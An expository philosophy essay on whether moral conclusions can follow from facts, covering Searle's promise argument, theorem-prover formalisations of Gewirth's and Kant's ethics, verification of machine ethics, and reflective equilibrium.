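Woods and Maguire, in *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory* (2017), object to letting norms vary so freely. They discuss Restall and Russell's theorem and a similar one by Daniel Singer, but much of their argument also applies to Russell's later theorem. If the meaning of "ought" ties certain duties to certain facts, then models that break those ties misrepresent the word, much as a model with a married bachelor would misrepresent "bachelor". They also point out that this kind of proof has little to do with morality. If we replaced the norms in Singer's models with a favourite octopus, we could prove in the same way that there is a gap between ordinary facts and facts about the octopus.

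Their main example is a famous derivation by Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones promised Smith the money.
3. By promising, he put himself under an obligation to pay.
4. So he is now under that obligation.
5. So he ought to pay.

The first step needs facts about English and the occasion, for example that Jones was speaking seriously and not acting in a play. The second step relies on what a promise is, since Searle thought that promising just means putting oneself under an obligation. The last two steps hold if other things are equal, meaning that nobody can give a reason why the obligation is void or why Jones should break it. Searle insisted that none of these additions is a moral premise. He thought that asking whether one ought to keep one's promises is as empty as asking whether triangles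 have three sides.

In Singer's theorem, a sentence is descriptive only if its truth in a given world never depends on which norms we combine with that world. But if Searle is right, we cannot combine a world in which Jones makes his promise with norms that don't oblige him to keep it. Since that combination does not exist, "Jones said the words" is not true in it. The sentence's truth then depends on the norms, so it counts as normative. This is absurd, because the sentence only reports what Jones said.

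Russell's definition avoids this result. "Jones said the words" stays descriptive, and if Searle's derivation works, it falls under her exception, since no permissible change of norms frees Jones from his obligation. But her theorem would then be true even if Searle had produced the counterexample to Hume's law he intended. Woods and Maguire therefore seem right that such theorems don't capture what Searle and his opponents disagreed about.

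Russell's definition can also wrongly classify a moral claim as descriptive. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau think that some moral claims are true because of the concepts they involve, such as the claim that it is wrong to torture people just because they have inconvenienced you. If they are right, this claim is true in every acceptable model, so Russell's definition makes it descriptive. Someone could also say that the claim that people ought to follow whatever rule best satisfies everyone's desires is true because of its concepts. On that view, the second model in the table is unacceptable and the investigator's argument succeeds.

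A defender of the theorem can answer that it concerns logic, not the meanings of particular words. Pigden explains the difference in *Hume on Is and Ought* with the argument "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife." Logic alone does not make this valid, since "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers" has the same form and is invalid. The argument about Fritz becomes logically valid if we add the premise that no bachelor has a wife, which is true by definition. Russell's theorem therefore bears on whether moral conclusions follow from facts by logic alone, while Searle's derivation bears on the separate question of whether they follow by logic together with definitions.

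Woods and Maguire grant that there is a purely logical gap but find it uninteresting, which seems too dismissive. If the investigator's argument needs a definition to be valid, she has to state the definition, and others can then ask whether it is true.

### Promises and duels

This is a problem for Searle's own definitions. Some critics thought that "other things being equal" conceals a moral judgement, because one has to judge whether anything outweighs the promise. Searle replied that he could move the phrase into the conclusion, which would become "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay." Pigden accepts that this would still be a moral conclusion.

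A more serious objection, which Pigden traces to R. M. Hare, is that a person can understand what promising is and still deny that promises create obligations. William Godwin did so in the 1790s. He argued that you ought to do what is just and ought not to do what is unjust, whatever you have promised. His view is eccentric, but he understood the word "promise", whereas someone who wondered whether a triangle has three sides would not understand the word "triangle".

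Pigden makes the same point with a duel. In 1829 Lord Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of plotting against English liberties, and Wellington challenged him. Under the rules of duelling, Winchilsea ought to have fought or apologised, and anyone who denied this would have misunderstood duelling. But many people who understood duelling thought it barbaric and didn't believe that a challenge gave anyone a moral duty to fight. All that follows from Wellington's challenge is what Winchilsea ought to have done *according to the rules of duelling*. In the same way, all that follows from Jones's words is that he ought to pay according to the rules of promising.

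Searle answered that people have only the obligations they have accepted, and that Winchilsea had not accepted any obligation to fight. Pigden replied with the example of Orestes, whose mother murdered his father, and who had obligations to both parents without having agreed to either. Even if Winchilsea had consented, by swearing as a young man to accept every challenge, it might still have been wrong of him to shoot at Wellington.

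An argument from desires can fail in the same way. Suppose the villagers have a custom of adopting whatever rule best satisfies everyone's desires. The investigator's findings then imply that, according to this custom, they ought to keep the rule against stealing. But a villager who doubts that the custom is good can accept this without agreeing that he ought to keep the rule, because the findings give him no reason to follow the custom.

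Hume might have been more sympathetic to the investigator than his reputation suggests. Elsewhere he defined a virtue as any quality of mind that gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval, which allowed him to argue from people's feelings to their duties. Pigden concludes that Hume denied only that logic could make this step without a definition. Pigden thinks Hume's definition is false, though, because a well-informed and impartial spectator could conceivably approve of something that is not a virtue.

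### Defining "right"

The investigator could use a definition of her own:

1. "Right" means "best satisfies aggregate desires".
2. The rule against stealing best satisfies aggregate desires.
3. Therefore, the rule against stealing is right.

This argument is valid, and its first premise looks like a statement about what English words mean, so she seems to have reached a moral conclusion without a moral premise. Others have tried to get from facts to moral conclusions in different ways. Mill relied on the word "desirable", and Alan Gewirth relied on claims that he thought anyone who acts has to make. If her definition is correct, she doesn't need either approach.

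Philosophers call Moore's objection to such definitions the open question argument. He was concerned with "good", but the argument works in the same way for "right":

1. If two expressions mean the same, we can replace one with the other in a question without changing what the question asks.
2. So if the definition is correct, "This rule best satisfies aggregate desires, but is it right?" asks the same thing as "This rule best satisfies aggregate desires, but does it best satisfy aggregate desires?"
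3. Anyone who understands the second question knows the answer, but someone can understand the first and still wonder.
4. So the two questions are different, and the definition is wrong.

People do ask whether what best satisfies everyone's desires is right. If banning a minority religion would best satisfy people's desires overall, someone could still wonder whether the ban is right, which is a different question from how well it satisfies those desires.

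The argument is weaker than it looks, because a correct definition need not be obvious. People use the word "knowledge" without being able to define it, and philosophers have argued for centuries about what it means. If a philosopher found the right definition, many competent speakers would probably still doubt it, and Moore's test would then reject a correct definition. So a question that seems open is evidence against a definition, but not proof that it is wrong. In this case the evidence is fairly strong, because the doubt persists among people who understand the definition exactly and have thought hard about it.

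The investigator could also give up the claim about meaning. Pigden's earlier paper *Logic and the autonomy of ethics* (1989) distinguishes two views. One is that moral words differ in meaning from all non-moral words, and the other is that moral properties differ from all non-moral properties. Moore believed both, but the second does not follow from the first, because two expressions can differ in meaning and still stand for the same thing, as "water" and "H2O" do. A philosopher who thinks that moral properties are natural ones, which scientists could in principle study, can therefore say that rightness *is* the satisfaction of aggregate desires, even though the words differ in meaning. Russell's theorem doesn't rule this out, because such results are consistent with every moral property being identical to some natural one, as Woods and Maguire note about the earlier theorems.

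The argument would then start from the premise "Rightness is the property of best satisfying aggregate desires." The investigator needs evidence for this premise, as chemists needed evidence for what water is. The chemists could collect samples of water and find out what explained its behaviour. She might likewise look for the property that explains why people call some things right and others wrong. But people's moral judgements have many causes. In the village that shuns whistlers, the search would lead to the threat of being shunned, not to anyone's desire for quiet.

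Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a further problem in the early 1990s. Suppose that the satisfaction of people's combined desires explains what people call "right" on one planet, while the keeping of agreements explains it on another. A traveller from the first planet says it is right to break an agreement when that would satisfy more desires, and her hosts on the second planet say it is not. If "right" worked like "water", the two planets would be using one word for two properties and both sides could be correct, just as there would be nothing to argue about if the hosts used "water" for a different chemical. Yet the traveller and her hosts do seem to disagree about what is right.

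The investigator could reply that the traveller and her hosts disagree about what to do, and that people can disagree in this way even if they use the word "right" for different properties. This reply is sensible, but if they could agree about which property each planet's word stands for and still disagree about what to do, then finding out that "right" stands for the satisfaction of aggregate desires would not tell anyone whether to satisfy those desires.

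### Premises that logic cannot supply

Logic therefore rules out only proofs that start solely from facts about what people want and conclude that they ought to follow a rule. Even such a proof can be valid if those facts would have the same consequence under any norms at all. Otherwise, anyone who argues from desires to duties needs a bridge premise linking the two, and they have to defend it by some other means, whether they call it a definition, an identity or a moral principle.

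The need for a bridge premise does not show that the premise is false, or that moral claims are not the sort of thing that can be true. Pigden points out that Russell proves similar results about other subjects. The fact that the Cambridge spies Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia does not entail that all the Cambridge spies did, and Blunt and Cairncross stayed behind. Facts about the past also do not entail anything substantial about the future. Nobody infers from this that general claims and predictions are neither true nor false.

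People also have good reasons to believe many general claims and predictions that their observations do not entail. No number of sunrises entails another one tomorrow, but people have good reason to expect one. Someone might likewise have good reason to accept the bridge premise, that right rules are those that best satisfy aggregate desires, even though no facts about desires entail it. But people can test a prediction by waiting to see what happens, and it is much less clear what would count as a test of the bridge premise. Woods and Maguire note that a logical barrier doesn't settle whether factual evidence can bear on moral claims at all. If one villager accepts the premise and her neighbour rejects it, neither has made a mistake in logic.

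## What does a computer-checked proof of a moral argument establish?

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought that people who reject morality make a mistake in logic. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that anyone who acts at all contradicts himself unless he accepts that every agent has certain rights. In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used a proof assistant to check a version of his argument.

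A proof assistant is a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. The user writes the axioms, definitions and theorem in a formal language. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (Goguen, 2006) compares theorem proving to a game in which the axioms are the starting position, each inference is a move, and the player wins by reaching the theorem. Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used, can also run programs that search for proof steps. Another of its tools, Nitpick, searches for models like the small universes in Russell's proof. If it finds a model in which all the axioms are true, the axioms don't contradict one another. If the theorem is false in that model, it doesn't follow from the axioms.

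### Rights for anyone who acts

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out his argument from the point of view of the person acting:

1. I act for a purpose, so I consider that purpose good, at least in the sense of worth achieving.
2. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to achieve them.
3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
4. So other people ought not to interfere with them. In other words, I have a right to them.
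5. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes. So I have to accept that every agent has the same right.

Gewirth called the resulting principle the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires people to respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as their own. Well-being includes life, health, food and not being stolen from. Even a burglar considers his purpose good in the sense of line 1, so if the argument works, he is committed to a principle that forbids burglary.

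Gewirth hoped to avoid Hume's law by starting from the judgements that agents have to make, instead of from facts about what they need. So, strictly speaking, his argument shows at most that every rational agent must *believe* that all agents have rights. He thought this was enough because, in his view, what a rational agent ought to do is what the agent is justified in thinking he ought to do.

### The premises that Isabelle needed

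*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) formalises the argument, which requires a logic that can handle both "ought" and "I". The paper uses José Carmo and Andrew Jones's version of deontic logic (the logic of obligation, permission and related notions), in which obligations can depend on circumstances. This makes "If you have hurt someone, you ought to apologise" compatible with "You ought not to hurt anyone."

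They represented "I" using a logic by the philosopher David Kaplan, in which a sentence is valid if it is true whenever anyone says it. "I am here now" is valid in this sense, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. This suits Gewirth's argument, which any agent is supposed to be able to follow in the first person.

The proof in Isabelle has these main steps:

| Step | What supports it |
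|---|---|
| I act for some purpose. | Starting assumption |
| That purpose is good for me. | Gewirth's premise about action |
| I need freedom and well-being for any purpose. | Gewirth's premise about agents |
| My freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me. | Gewirth's premise that whatever I need for a good purpose is good |
| I ought to have freedom and well-being. | Added premise: what is necessarily good for an agent ought to be the case, if it is possible |
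| It ought to be possible for me to have them. | Added premise: if something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible |
| Nobody ought to interfere with them. | Added premise: somebody interferes with a thing exactly when that thing is impossible |
| I have a right to them. | Definition of a right |

Since "I" could be anyone, every agent has the right. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also added the premises that anyone who is an agent is essentially one, and that everyone could have freedom and well-being and could also lack them. They needed the last premise because in their logic nothing impossible or unavoidable can be obligatory.

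An ordinary laptop can check the whole proof in under a second. Nitpick found a model of the axioms, so they are consistent. But the model has only one inhabitant, so it can't show what the axioms imply when two people's rights conflict.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that their work revealed and fixed some minor issues in Gewirth's theory. But one of the premises they added, about interference, has a false consequence. It is an "if and only if" statement, so it implies that if an incurable illness makes someone's well-being impossible, somebody must be interfering with it. The premise still passed every check. A better definition of interference might avoid the problem, but Isabelle's checks could not have shown that one was needed.

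### From "good for me" to "ought"

Philosophers were arguing about the step from "good for me" to "ought" long before anyone formalised it. *Gewirth's Argument* (2021), a Pomona College course handout, sets out Gewirth's own defence of it. Suppose other people have no duty to leave my freedom and well-being alone. Then they may take both away, so it is permissible that I don't have them. But I have already said that I must have them, which is a contradiction.

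The difficulty is that "must" can express a need, while "may" expresses permission. Suppose Rosa and Tom will both die without the hospital's only kidney. Rosa can think that she must have it, and do all she can to get it, without thinking that Tom would be wrong to get it first. A defender of Gewirth might answer that Rosa cannot regard her own death as acceptable. She can't welcome it, but she can fight it without believing that anyone has a duty to prevent it.

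The gap is easier to see in the formal version, where the added premise is that whatever is necessarily good *for an agent* ought to be the case. The words "for an agent" have no counterpart in "ought to be the case". Mill dropped the words "to Rosa" in much the same way when he explained his proof. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call the obligation instrumental, meaning that it serves the agent's purposes, but their logic has no separate symbol for an instrumental "ought". Tom could agree that freedom is necessarily good for Rosa and that she has reason to protect it, but still deny that her freedom ought to matter to him.

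A comment in *Theory GewirthArgument*, the file that contains the proof, describes the premise as the weakest one found that would complete the argument. The premise covers only things that are good for an agent almost by definition, so it doesn't imply that people ought to get everything they want.

In the original 2018 version, they proved only that each agent can truly say, "I have a right to my freedom and well-being." An egoist could accept that, since he would expect Rosa to speak up for herself just as he does. In April 2019 they added the stronger result Gewirth needs: from any agent's standpoint, *every* agent has this right. They say they confirmed his claim that the move from "I" to everyone is purely logical, given Kaplan's notion of validity. The inference is logical, but the added premise already applies to every agent. Tom therefore has to accept an obligation based on what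 is good for Rosa before the argument reaches its conclusion.

Beyleveld has defended Gewirth's argument at book length, but in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2012) he acknowledges that Gewirth's claim has met with "widespread scepticism". *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, another defence, says that many philosophers, including Alasdair MacIntyre and Bernard Williams, misrepresented the argument. The formal proof should help with misreadings, because anyone who rejects the conclusion can now point to the premise they reject, but it gives them no new reason to accept that premise.

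### Lies, jokes and a faulty definition

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) uses Isabelle to work out the consequences of a moral principle rather than trying to prove one. The principle is Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which tells people to act only on maxims, or personal principles of action, that they could also will everyone to follow. Singh represents a maxim by its circumstances, act and goal, for example "When I am short of money, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, in order to get some easily."

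In Singh's system, a person wills a maxim if she does the act whenever the circumstances hold. The maxim is effective if she achieves the goal when she wills it and doesn't achieve the goal when she doesn't. A maxim is prohibited if it would stop being effective once everyone willed it. False promises to repay a loan fail this test because lenders would stop lending. Singh used Nitpick to show that this rule does not follow from the underlying deontic logic, so she added it as an axiom.

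She then proved that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible. Both involve saying something false, but she defined a lie as having a goal that can be achieved only if somebody believes it, whereas a joke can achieve its goal without being believed. She also assumed that if everyone told the same falsehood, nobody would believe it. If everyone lied, then, liars would fail to achieve their goals, but people could still amuse one another with jokes. The result depends mostly on the definitions and this factual assumption about trust.

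Singh also proved that you may lie to a murderer who hides his intentions and asks where his victim is. She followed the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who argued that this is lying to a liar, and she wrote down several common-sense assumptions about what the murderer and others would believe. But according to a note beside the proof, the proof uses none of these assumptions, which is a reason to look more closely at the definitions.

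One definition is faulty. Singh found that her axiom leads to a contradiction unless it excludes maxims like "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal. She therefore applied the axiom only to "well-formed" maxims. However, the formula she gives for these, taken literally, requires that in every possible world the circumstances hold, the person does not do the act, and nobody achieves the goal. It then follows that:

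1. The person never wills the maxim, so it is never true that everyone wills it.
2. "If everyone willed it, it would not be effective" is therefore true for a trivial reason.
3. So the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim, including those about jokes.

On this reading, Singh could prove that jokes are permissible only if the proof's assumptions contradict her axiom, and anything follows from a contradiction. Isabelle checks formulas but cannot compare them with the English explanations beside them. Someone could probably repair the definition after finding the mistake.

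Even with a better definition, somebody has to choose which maxim to test. A man called John Doe could adopt the maxim "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get money." This passes Kant's test, because if everyone adopted it, only people called John Doe would lie, and people would still trust everyone else. Singh accepts that users of her system must decide which circumstances are morally relevant, and leaves that problem to future work.

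### When nobody agrees on the right answer

Engineers who build machines to follow ethical rules want to prove that the machines always do the right thing, but people disagree about what that is. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) ask what can still be verified. One suggestion is to have the people affected approve a ranked list of values, and to count the machine as correct if it follows the list. Dennis and Fisher argue against this with an example from their own work, a smart home that had to respond to a fire at night.

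The home followed the principle of double effect, which among other things forbids using a bad result as a means to a good one. The researchers valued people's safety at +10 and having the lights on at −1, because the lights use electricity. At night, people could see to leave the house only with the lights on. The lights were therefore a bad result used as a means to safety, so the program ruled out the evacuation, even though the total would have been +9.

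Each line of this specification looks sensible, and the people in the house might well have approved it. The researchers at first disagreed about how to correct it. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of having the lights on, so that the bad result is no longer a means to anyone's safety.

Dennis and Fisher propose checking two kinds of property. One is that the program applies its rules correctly, for example by never choosing an option that its own rules rank below another. They checked this for a robot that followed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which tell robots to protect people, obey orders and protect themselves, in that order of priority. They used model checking, in which software examines every possible course of events in a model of the system. For every possible ranking of two or three available tasks, the robot failed to protect itself only when each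 alternative would have broken a higher law.

The other kind of property is that the machine makes the right choice in particular scenarios. For example, the smart home should evacuate in any fire, day or night, and an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing should use a public road only if no empty field is available. Checks like these can catch a mistake in the rules themselves, as they would have with the smart home. But they depend on somebody knowing the right answer, so they are least useful in the dilemmas that prompted Dennis and Fisher's question.

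In an earlier paper, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) suggested that without an agreed moral framework, machines of this kind can at best choose the right outcome most of the time. People would have to agree on which outcomes were right to confirm even that.

### Priorities as inputs

Drechsler and Plump (2026) make the choice of values explicit in *Formal Raising*. They propose training AI systems, from early in development, using a program that compares possible actions by checking them against a list of ethical properties. They have written the program, but using it in training is still a proposal.

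Each property has a priority, such as 100 for protecting life, 90 for avoiding serious harm, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. To compare two actions, the program works down from the highest priority until it reaches a level where one action violates fewer properties than the other, and it chooses that action. If an attacker asks where somebody is, the program chooses the lie, because the truth would endanger a life and a lie would only violate truthfulness. This requires no special exception for lies that save lives. Some properties can also be strict rules, and the program rejects any action that breaks one if an alternative breaks none.

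The method ignores how many people an action affects. Endangering one person and endangering a hundred people each count as a single violation of the same property, so two actions that differ only in this number tie. The program reports ties instead of settling them arbitrarily, but most people would not consider the choice between one death and a hundred a tie. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that other versions could use quantities of risk. The designers would then have to decide how to weigh one person's risk against another's.

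Drechsler and Plump warn that formalizing an ethical model does not prove that its ethics are correct. Suppose a hospital could prevent serious harm to a patient by disclosing confidential information. With the priorities above, the program recommends disclosure. If another hospital ranks privacy above preventing serious harm, the same program recommends silence, and the proof that it followed its priorities is equally good in both cases. The result also depends on an accurate description of the situation. If someone describes a manipulative remark as ordinary advice, the program will find nothing wrong with it.

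Charisi and colleagues point out that when designers choose a set of ethical principles, they settle long-standing philosophical disputes ad hoc. A declared list of priorities at least shows people what the designers decided.

### What a consistency check can do for the investigator

If the investigator who wants to base morality on aggregate desires formalised her argument, Isabelle would confirm at once that it is valid. She could learn more by adding her other moral beliefs. Suppose she believes all of these:

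1. A rule is right if and only if it best satisfies aggregate desires.
2. In this country, a ban on a minority religion would best satisfy aggregate desires.
3. The ban would not be right.

A theorem prover would derive a contradiction from the three beliefs, which proves that at least one is false but not which one. She could give up the principle, look again at the evidence about desires, or decide that the ban is right after all. Three beliefs are few enough to check by hand, but with 50 beliefs and several definitions she could easily miss a contradiction.

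People can miss contradictions even in short arguments. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) reports that a theorem prover found an unnoticed inconsistency in Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God. Provers also confirmed that Gödel's theory implies that everything true is necessarily true, which many people would reject. Some philosophers responded by changing the premises. A moral philosopher can likewise reject a principle because of what a proof shows it implies. But her judgement that the consequence is wrong is another premise that the prover cannot check.

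### Which logic of obligation?

A proof also depends on the logic in which somebody writes it. Benzmüller and colleagues show how much difference this can make with an example based on European data protection law:

1. A company ought to process personal data lawfully.
2. If it has processed someone's data unlawfully, it ought to erase them.
3. It ought to be the case that if the company processes the data lawfully, it keeps them.
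4. The company has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

In standard deontic logic, the best-known system, these seemingly consistent statements lead to a contradiction. Lines 1 and 3 imply that the company ought to keep Peter's data, lines 2 and 4 imply that it ought to erase them, and an axiom of that logic rules out conflicting obligations. Since anything follows from a contradiction, Isabelle also proved that somebody ought to kill Mary, who has nothing to do with the case.

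Benzmüller and colleagues then used a different logic, Lennart Åqvist's system E. In this system, what ought to happen in given circumstances is what happens in the best possible worlds where those circumstances hold. In the best worlds where the company has already broken the law, it erases the data. The duty to keep the data applies only where the company has obeyed the law. Rewriting the rules in this form removes both the contradiction and the obligation to kill Mary.

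We can see that system E handles this example better without relying on a moral theory, but other differences between logics are matters of moral dispute. For example, a father may be able to feed his hungry child only by stealing bread. Some people think that the less important duty lapses, so he does nothing wrong if he takes the bread. Others think that both duties still bind him, and that he owes the baker an apology even if he was right to take it. Standard deontic logic fits the first view, because it treats "he ought to take the bread" and "he ought not to take it" as contradictory. According to 3:16 AM's *Ruth Barcan Marcus and Modality 7 Moral Logic*, the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus complained that classical deontic logic requires a single winning duty in every situation, although real duties can conflict without an easy answer.

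System E also makes assumptions. *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL (2023)* notes that the usual way of evaluating obligations by the best worlds assumes, in effect, that there is a best of all possible worlds. David Lewis rejected this assumption. If adding one more happy person always made a world better, for example, no world would be the best. Logicians have developed variants that don't need the assumption. The logic behind the Gewirth proof assumes that no one is obligated to do the impossible, so anyone who thinks a debtor still ought to pay when he no longer can disagrees with that logic.

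Choosing a logic can mean taking a side on a moral question, even if the logic is meant only to spell out what "ought" means. People disagree about whether the meaning of "ought" rules out conflicting duties, and their views about cases like the father's influence which side they take. Benzmüller and colleagues designed their framework so that users can replace the logic and run the same argument again. If the conclusion follows in every logic that the two sides take seriously, they can set this dispute aside. Otherwise, they have to decide whether the father owes the baker an apology before they can agree on which proof to trust.

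## Can a value system be confirmed by evidence or agreement instead of proof?

Most knowledge does not depend on proof. Doctors cannot derive from axioms that smoking causes lung cancer, but they have excellent evidence that it does. Someone who gives up on proving a value system might still hope to support it the way scientists support a theory, by testing it against observations and the judgement of other competent people.

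Gilbert Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, begins with a principle that people seem able to test, which is that if either one person or five people must die, you should always choose the one death. A doctor with six accident victims can save the most badly injured one or the other five. It seems right to save the five, which confirms the principle. But another doctor could save five dying patients by cutting up a healthy man and giving them his organs. Almost everyone thinks this would be wrong, even though the principle requires it.

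Physicists also use thought experiments like these, but they can test their theories by observation too. Harman asks whether moral views can be tested that way. Suppose a woman turns a corner and sees children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. She sees that this is wrong without having to work it out. Harman accepts that this is an observation in one sense. It depends on the moral views she already holds, but recognising a cat or a child also depends on what a person already knows.

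He thinks the difference lies in what explains the observation. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "There goes a proton", the best explanation of his thought includes a proton that made the trail. If his training alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would not be evidence of a proton. To explain why the woman thinks "That's wrong", we need the children, the petrol, the cat and her moral upbringing. We don't seem to need to assume that burning the cat really is wrong, so her thought seems to be evidence about her and not about wrongness.

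Comparing morality to mathematics does not show that evidence can confirm a value system. Nobody can see the number 12, but scientists use arithmetic to explain their observations, which indirectly supports arithmetic. According to Harman, they never seem to need a purely moral assumption to explain what they observe.

### Does injustice explain anything?

Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts pass an ordinary test of relevance, quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. If an assumption is completely irrelevant to a fact, that fact would have been true even if the assumption had been false. If what the children did had not been wrong, they would have had to be doing something different, such as drying the cat with a towel, and the woman would not have thought it wrong. So the wrongness seems relevant to what she thought. Sturgeon argued in the same way that Hitler's depravity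 helps explain the Holocaust, because a morally decent man in his place would never have ordered it.

This test may be too easy to pass. Suppose a villager believes that all loud noises are unlucky. On her theory, if last night's thunder had not been unlucky, it would have been quiet and nobody would have woken up. It doesn't follow that bad luck woke anyone. Sturgeon could answer that physicists also rely on their theory when they say what would have happened without a proton. That is fair, but the theory of protons had to predict results that rival theories got wrong, and it is hard to find a moral theory that has done this.

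Suppose the hungry villagers storm the barn. One historian says they rebelled because the grain rule was unjust. Another says they rebelled because they were hungry, could see the full barn and *believed* the rule was unjust. The second explanation works whether or not the rule was unjust.

A follower of Sturgeon can reply that the injustice of the rule consists of facts like the hunger and the full barn, so the second historian has mentioned it without using the word. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), a set of course notes, discusses Sturgeon's example of Woodworth, a naval officer who was supposed to rescue stranded settlers. A historian described Woodworth as "no damned good". Sturgeon thought that being no good was identical to having certain character traits, and that people discover this the way chemists discovered what water is. According to the notes, he has trouble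 explaining how anyone makes such discoveries.

Harman was not a sceptic about morality either. He pointed out that facts about the average American never explain what any particular American does, yet we can have evidence about the average American, because those facts are made up of facts about individuals. Moral facts might likewise be made up of facts that do explain what we observe. The investigator could say this of rightness, claiming that it is identical to the satisfaction of aggregate desires. Her survey of the villagers would then be evidence about what is right, but only if that claim is true. Logic could not supply this premise, and nothing she observes in the village seems to test it.

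### Adjusting principles and judgements

Even without observations of that kind, people can compare principles with their judgements about cases, as Harman did with the man in Room 306. John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for a more careful version of this method. Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes it as adjusting principles and judgements to each other in the light of relevant arguments and theories.

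A person starts with her considered judgements, the ones she makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. (The family that owns the grain has something to gain from the rule about grain, so its judgement of that rule would not qualify.) She looks for principles that account for these judgements. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she may revise either one. She has reached equilibrium when her principles and judgements all agree.

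*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) gives an example based on an article by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. The example concerns the principle that a person must let five people die if saving them requires killing one.

| Case | Judgement at first | What the principle implies |
|---|---|---|
| A judge could frame and execute an innocent person to stop rioters killing five hostages | Wrong | Wrong |
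| A bystander could divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five | Permissible | Wrong |
| A bystander on a bridge could push a man in front of the trolley to save five workmen | Wrong | Wrong |

The principle fits the first and third cases but not the second. One solution is to keep the principle and conclude that the bystander must not divert the trolley. Another is to change the principle so that people may redirect an existing danger but may not create a new one. The revised principle fits all three judgements but is more complicated, and it needs testing on new cases, such as whether an engineer may divert a flood from a town to a farm where one family lives.

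Freivogel used a computer model that scores each combination of principles and judgements. Fit between the two counts for 55% of the score, the simplicity and scope of the principles for 35%, and closeness to the original judgements for 10%. In the example, the program kept the simple principle and dropped the judgement about the trolley. Someone who gave more weight to her original judgements might do the opposite, and the method doesn't determine how much weight they deserve.

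The investigator faces the same kind of choice when she learns from a theorem prover that her principle about aggregate desires conflicts with her beliefs about the ban on a minority religion. In reflective equilibrium, she decides which to give up by considering everything else she believes, including what she knows about psychology and history. She might notice, for instance, that she would drop the principle in many other cases too.

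### Coherent and wrong

A set of beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be false, like the story in a well-planned novel. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) described someone one of whose considered judgements is that people are morally required to kill at random. He may be calm, well informed and confident, with nothing to gain. If he adjusts his principles to fit that judgement, he could reach an equilibrium that nobody else would think justified.

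Kelly and McGrath concluded that people should start only from judgements they are justified in holding. This would exclude the random killer, but people would need to know which moral judgements are justified before using the method, and many wanted the method to tell them that. The method's defenders prefer to admit all considered judgements and reject the bad ones later, when all the relevant arguments are available. Knight compares the killer to a scientist whose commitment to creationism makes his findings unreasonable, even though he seems to follow scientific procedure. The comparison helps, but the killer can reject each conflicting judgement as a mistake, while a creationist has to explain away fossils he did not choose.

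T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, says we can accept that someone has followed it conscientiously without accepting his principles as justified. Scanlon says we should look for the point where that person's reasoning diverged from ours and ask who made the better decision there. This sensible advice implies that reaching equilibrium doesn't by itself justify a value system, because we still have to judge the decisions that led to it.

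People who start with less extreme views may also reach different conclusions. Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each about seven sentences, and started two simulated agents with different commitments in each. In 2,444 pairs, each agent reached exactly one full equilibrium, but the two agents reached the same one in only 648 of those pairs, about 27%. Their views did move closer together on a weaker measure, as the share of the pairs he compared whose commitments could be combined without contradiction rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end.

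Freivogel also tested whether the method can justify anything at all. Using 30 sets of arguments, he started agents from all 2,186 possible sets of commitments. With a typical set of arguments, 870 of these starting points led to just 22 different full equilibria, so the method eliminates most combinations of views. But for every sentence, some agents ended up accepting it and others rejecting it.

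Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, are more pessimistic. Their agents consider cases one at a time, which is closer to how most people think about ethics. An agent whose principle conflicts with an intuition can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or change how closely cases have to fit it. Agents who make different choices can end up with different principles, even if they start with the same principles and intuitions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suggest that when real communities agree, it is probably because their members influence one another.

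Even if reflection did lead people to agree, they might not be getting closer to the truth. The sentences in Freivogel's model have no content, so his agents have no facts to discover, yet they still come to agree more. He thinks this is because the model rewards simple theories with wide scope. Moral philosophers also like simple theories, and might converge for the same reason.

### Checking an instrument against itself

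A cook who distrusts her kitchen scales can test them with a bag of sugar whose weight she already knows. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues in effect that moral realists have no bag of sugar. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Ancestors who thought they ought to look after their children left more descendants than those who didn't.
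2. According to realists, what is truly valuable does not depend on what anyone values.
3. If selection had nothing to do with these independent truths, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if it had led people to them. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.
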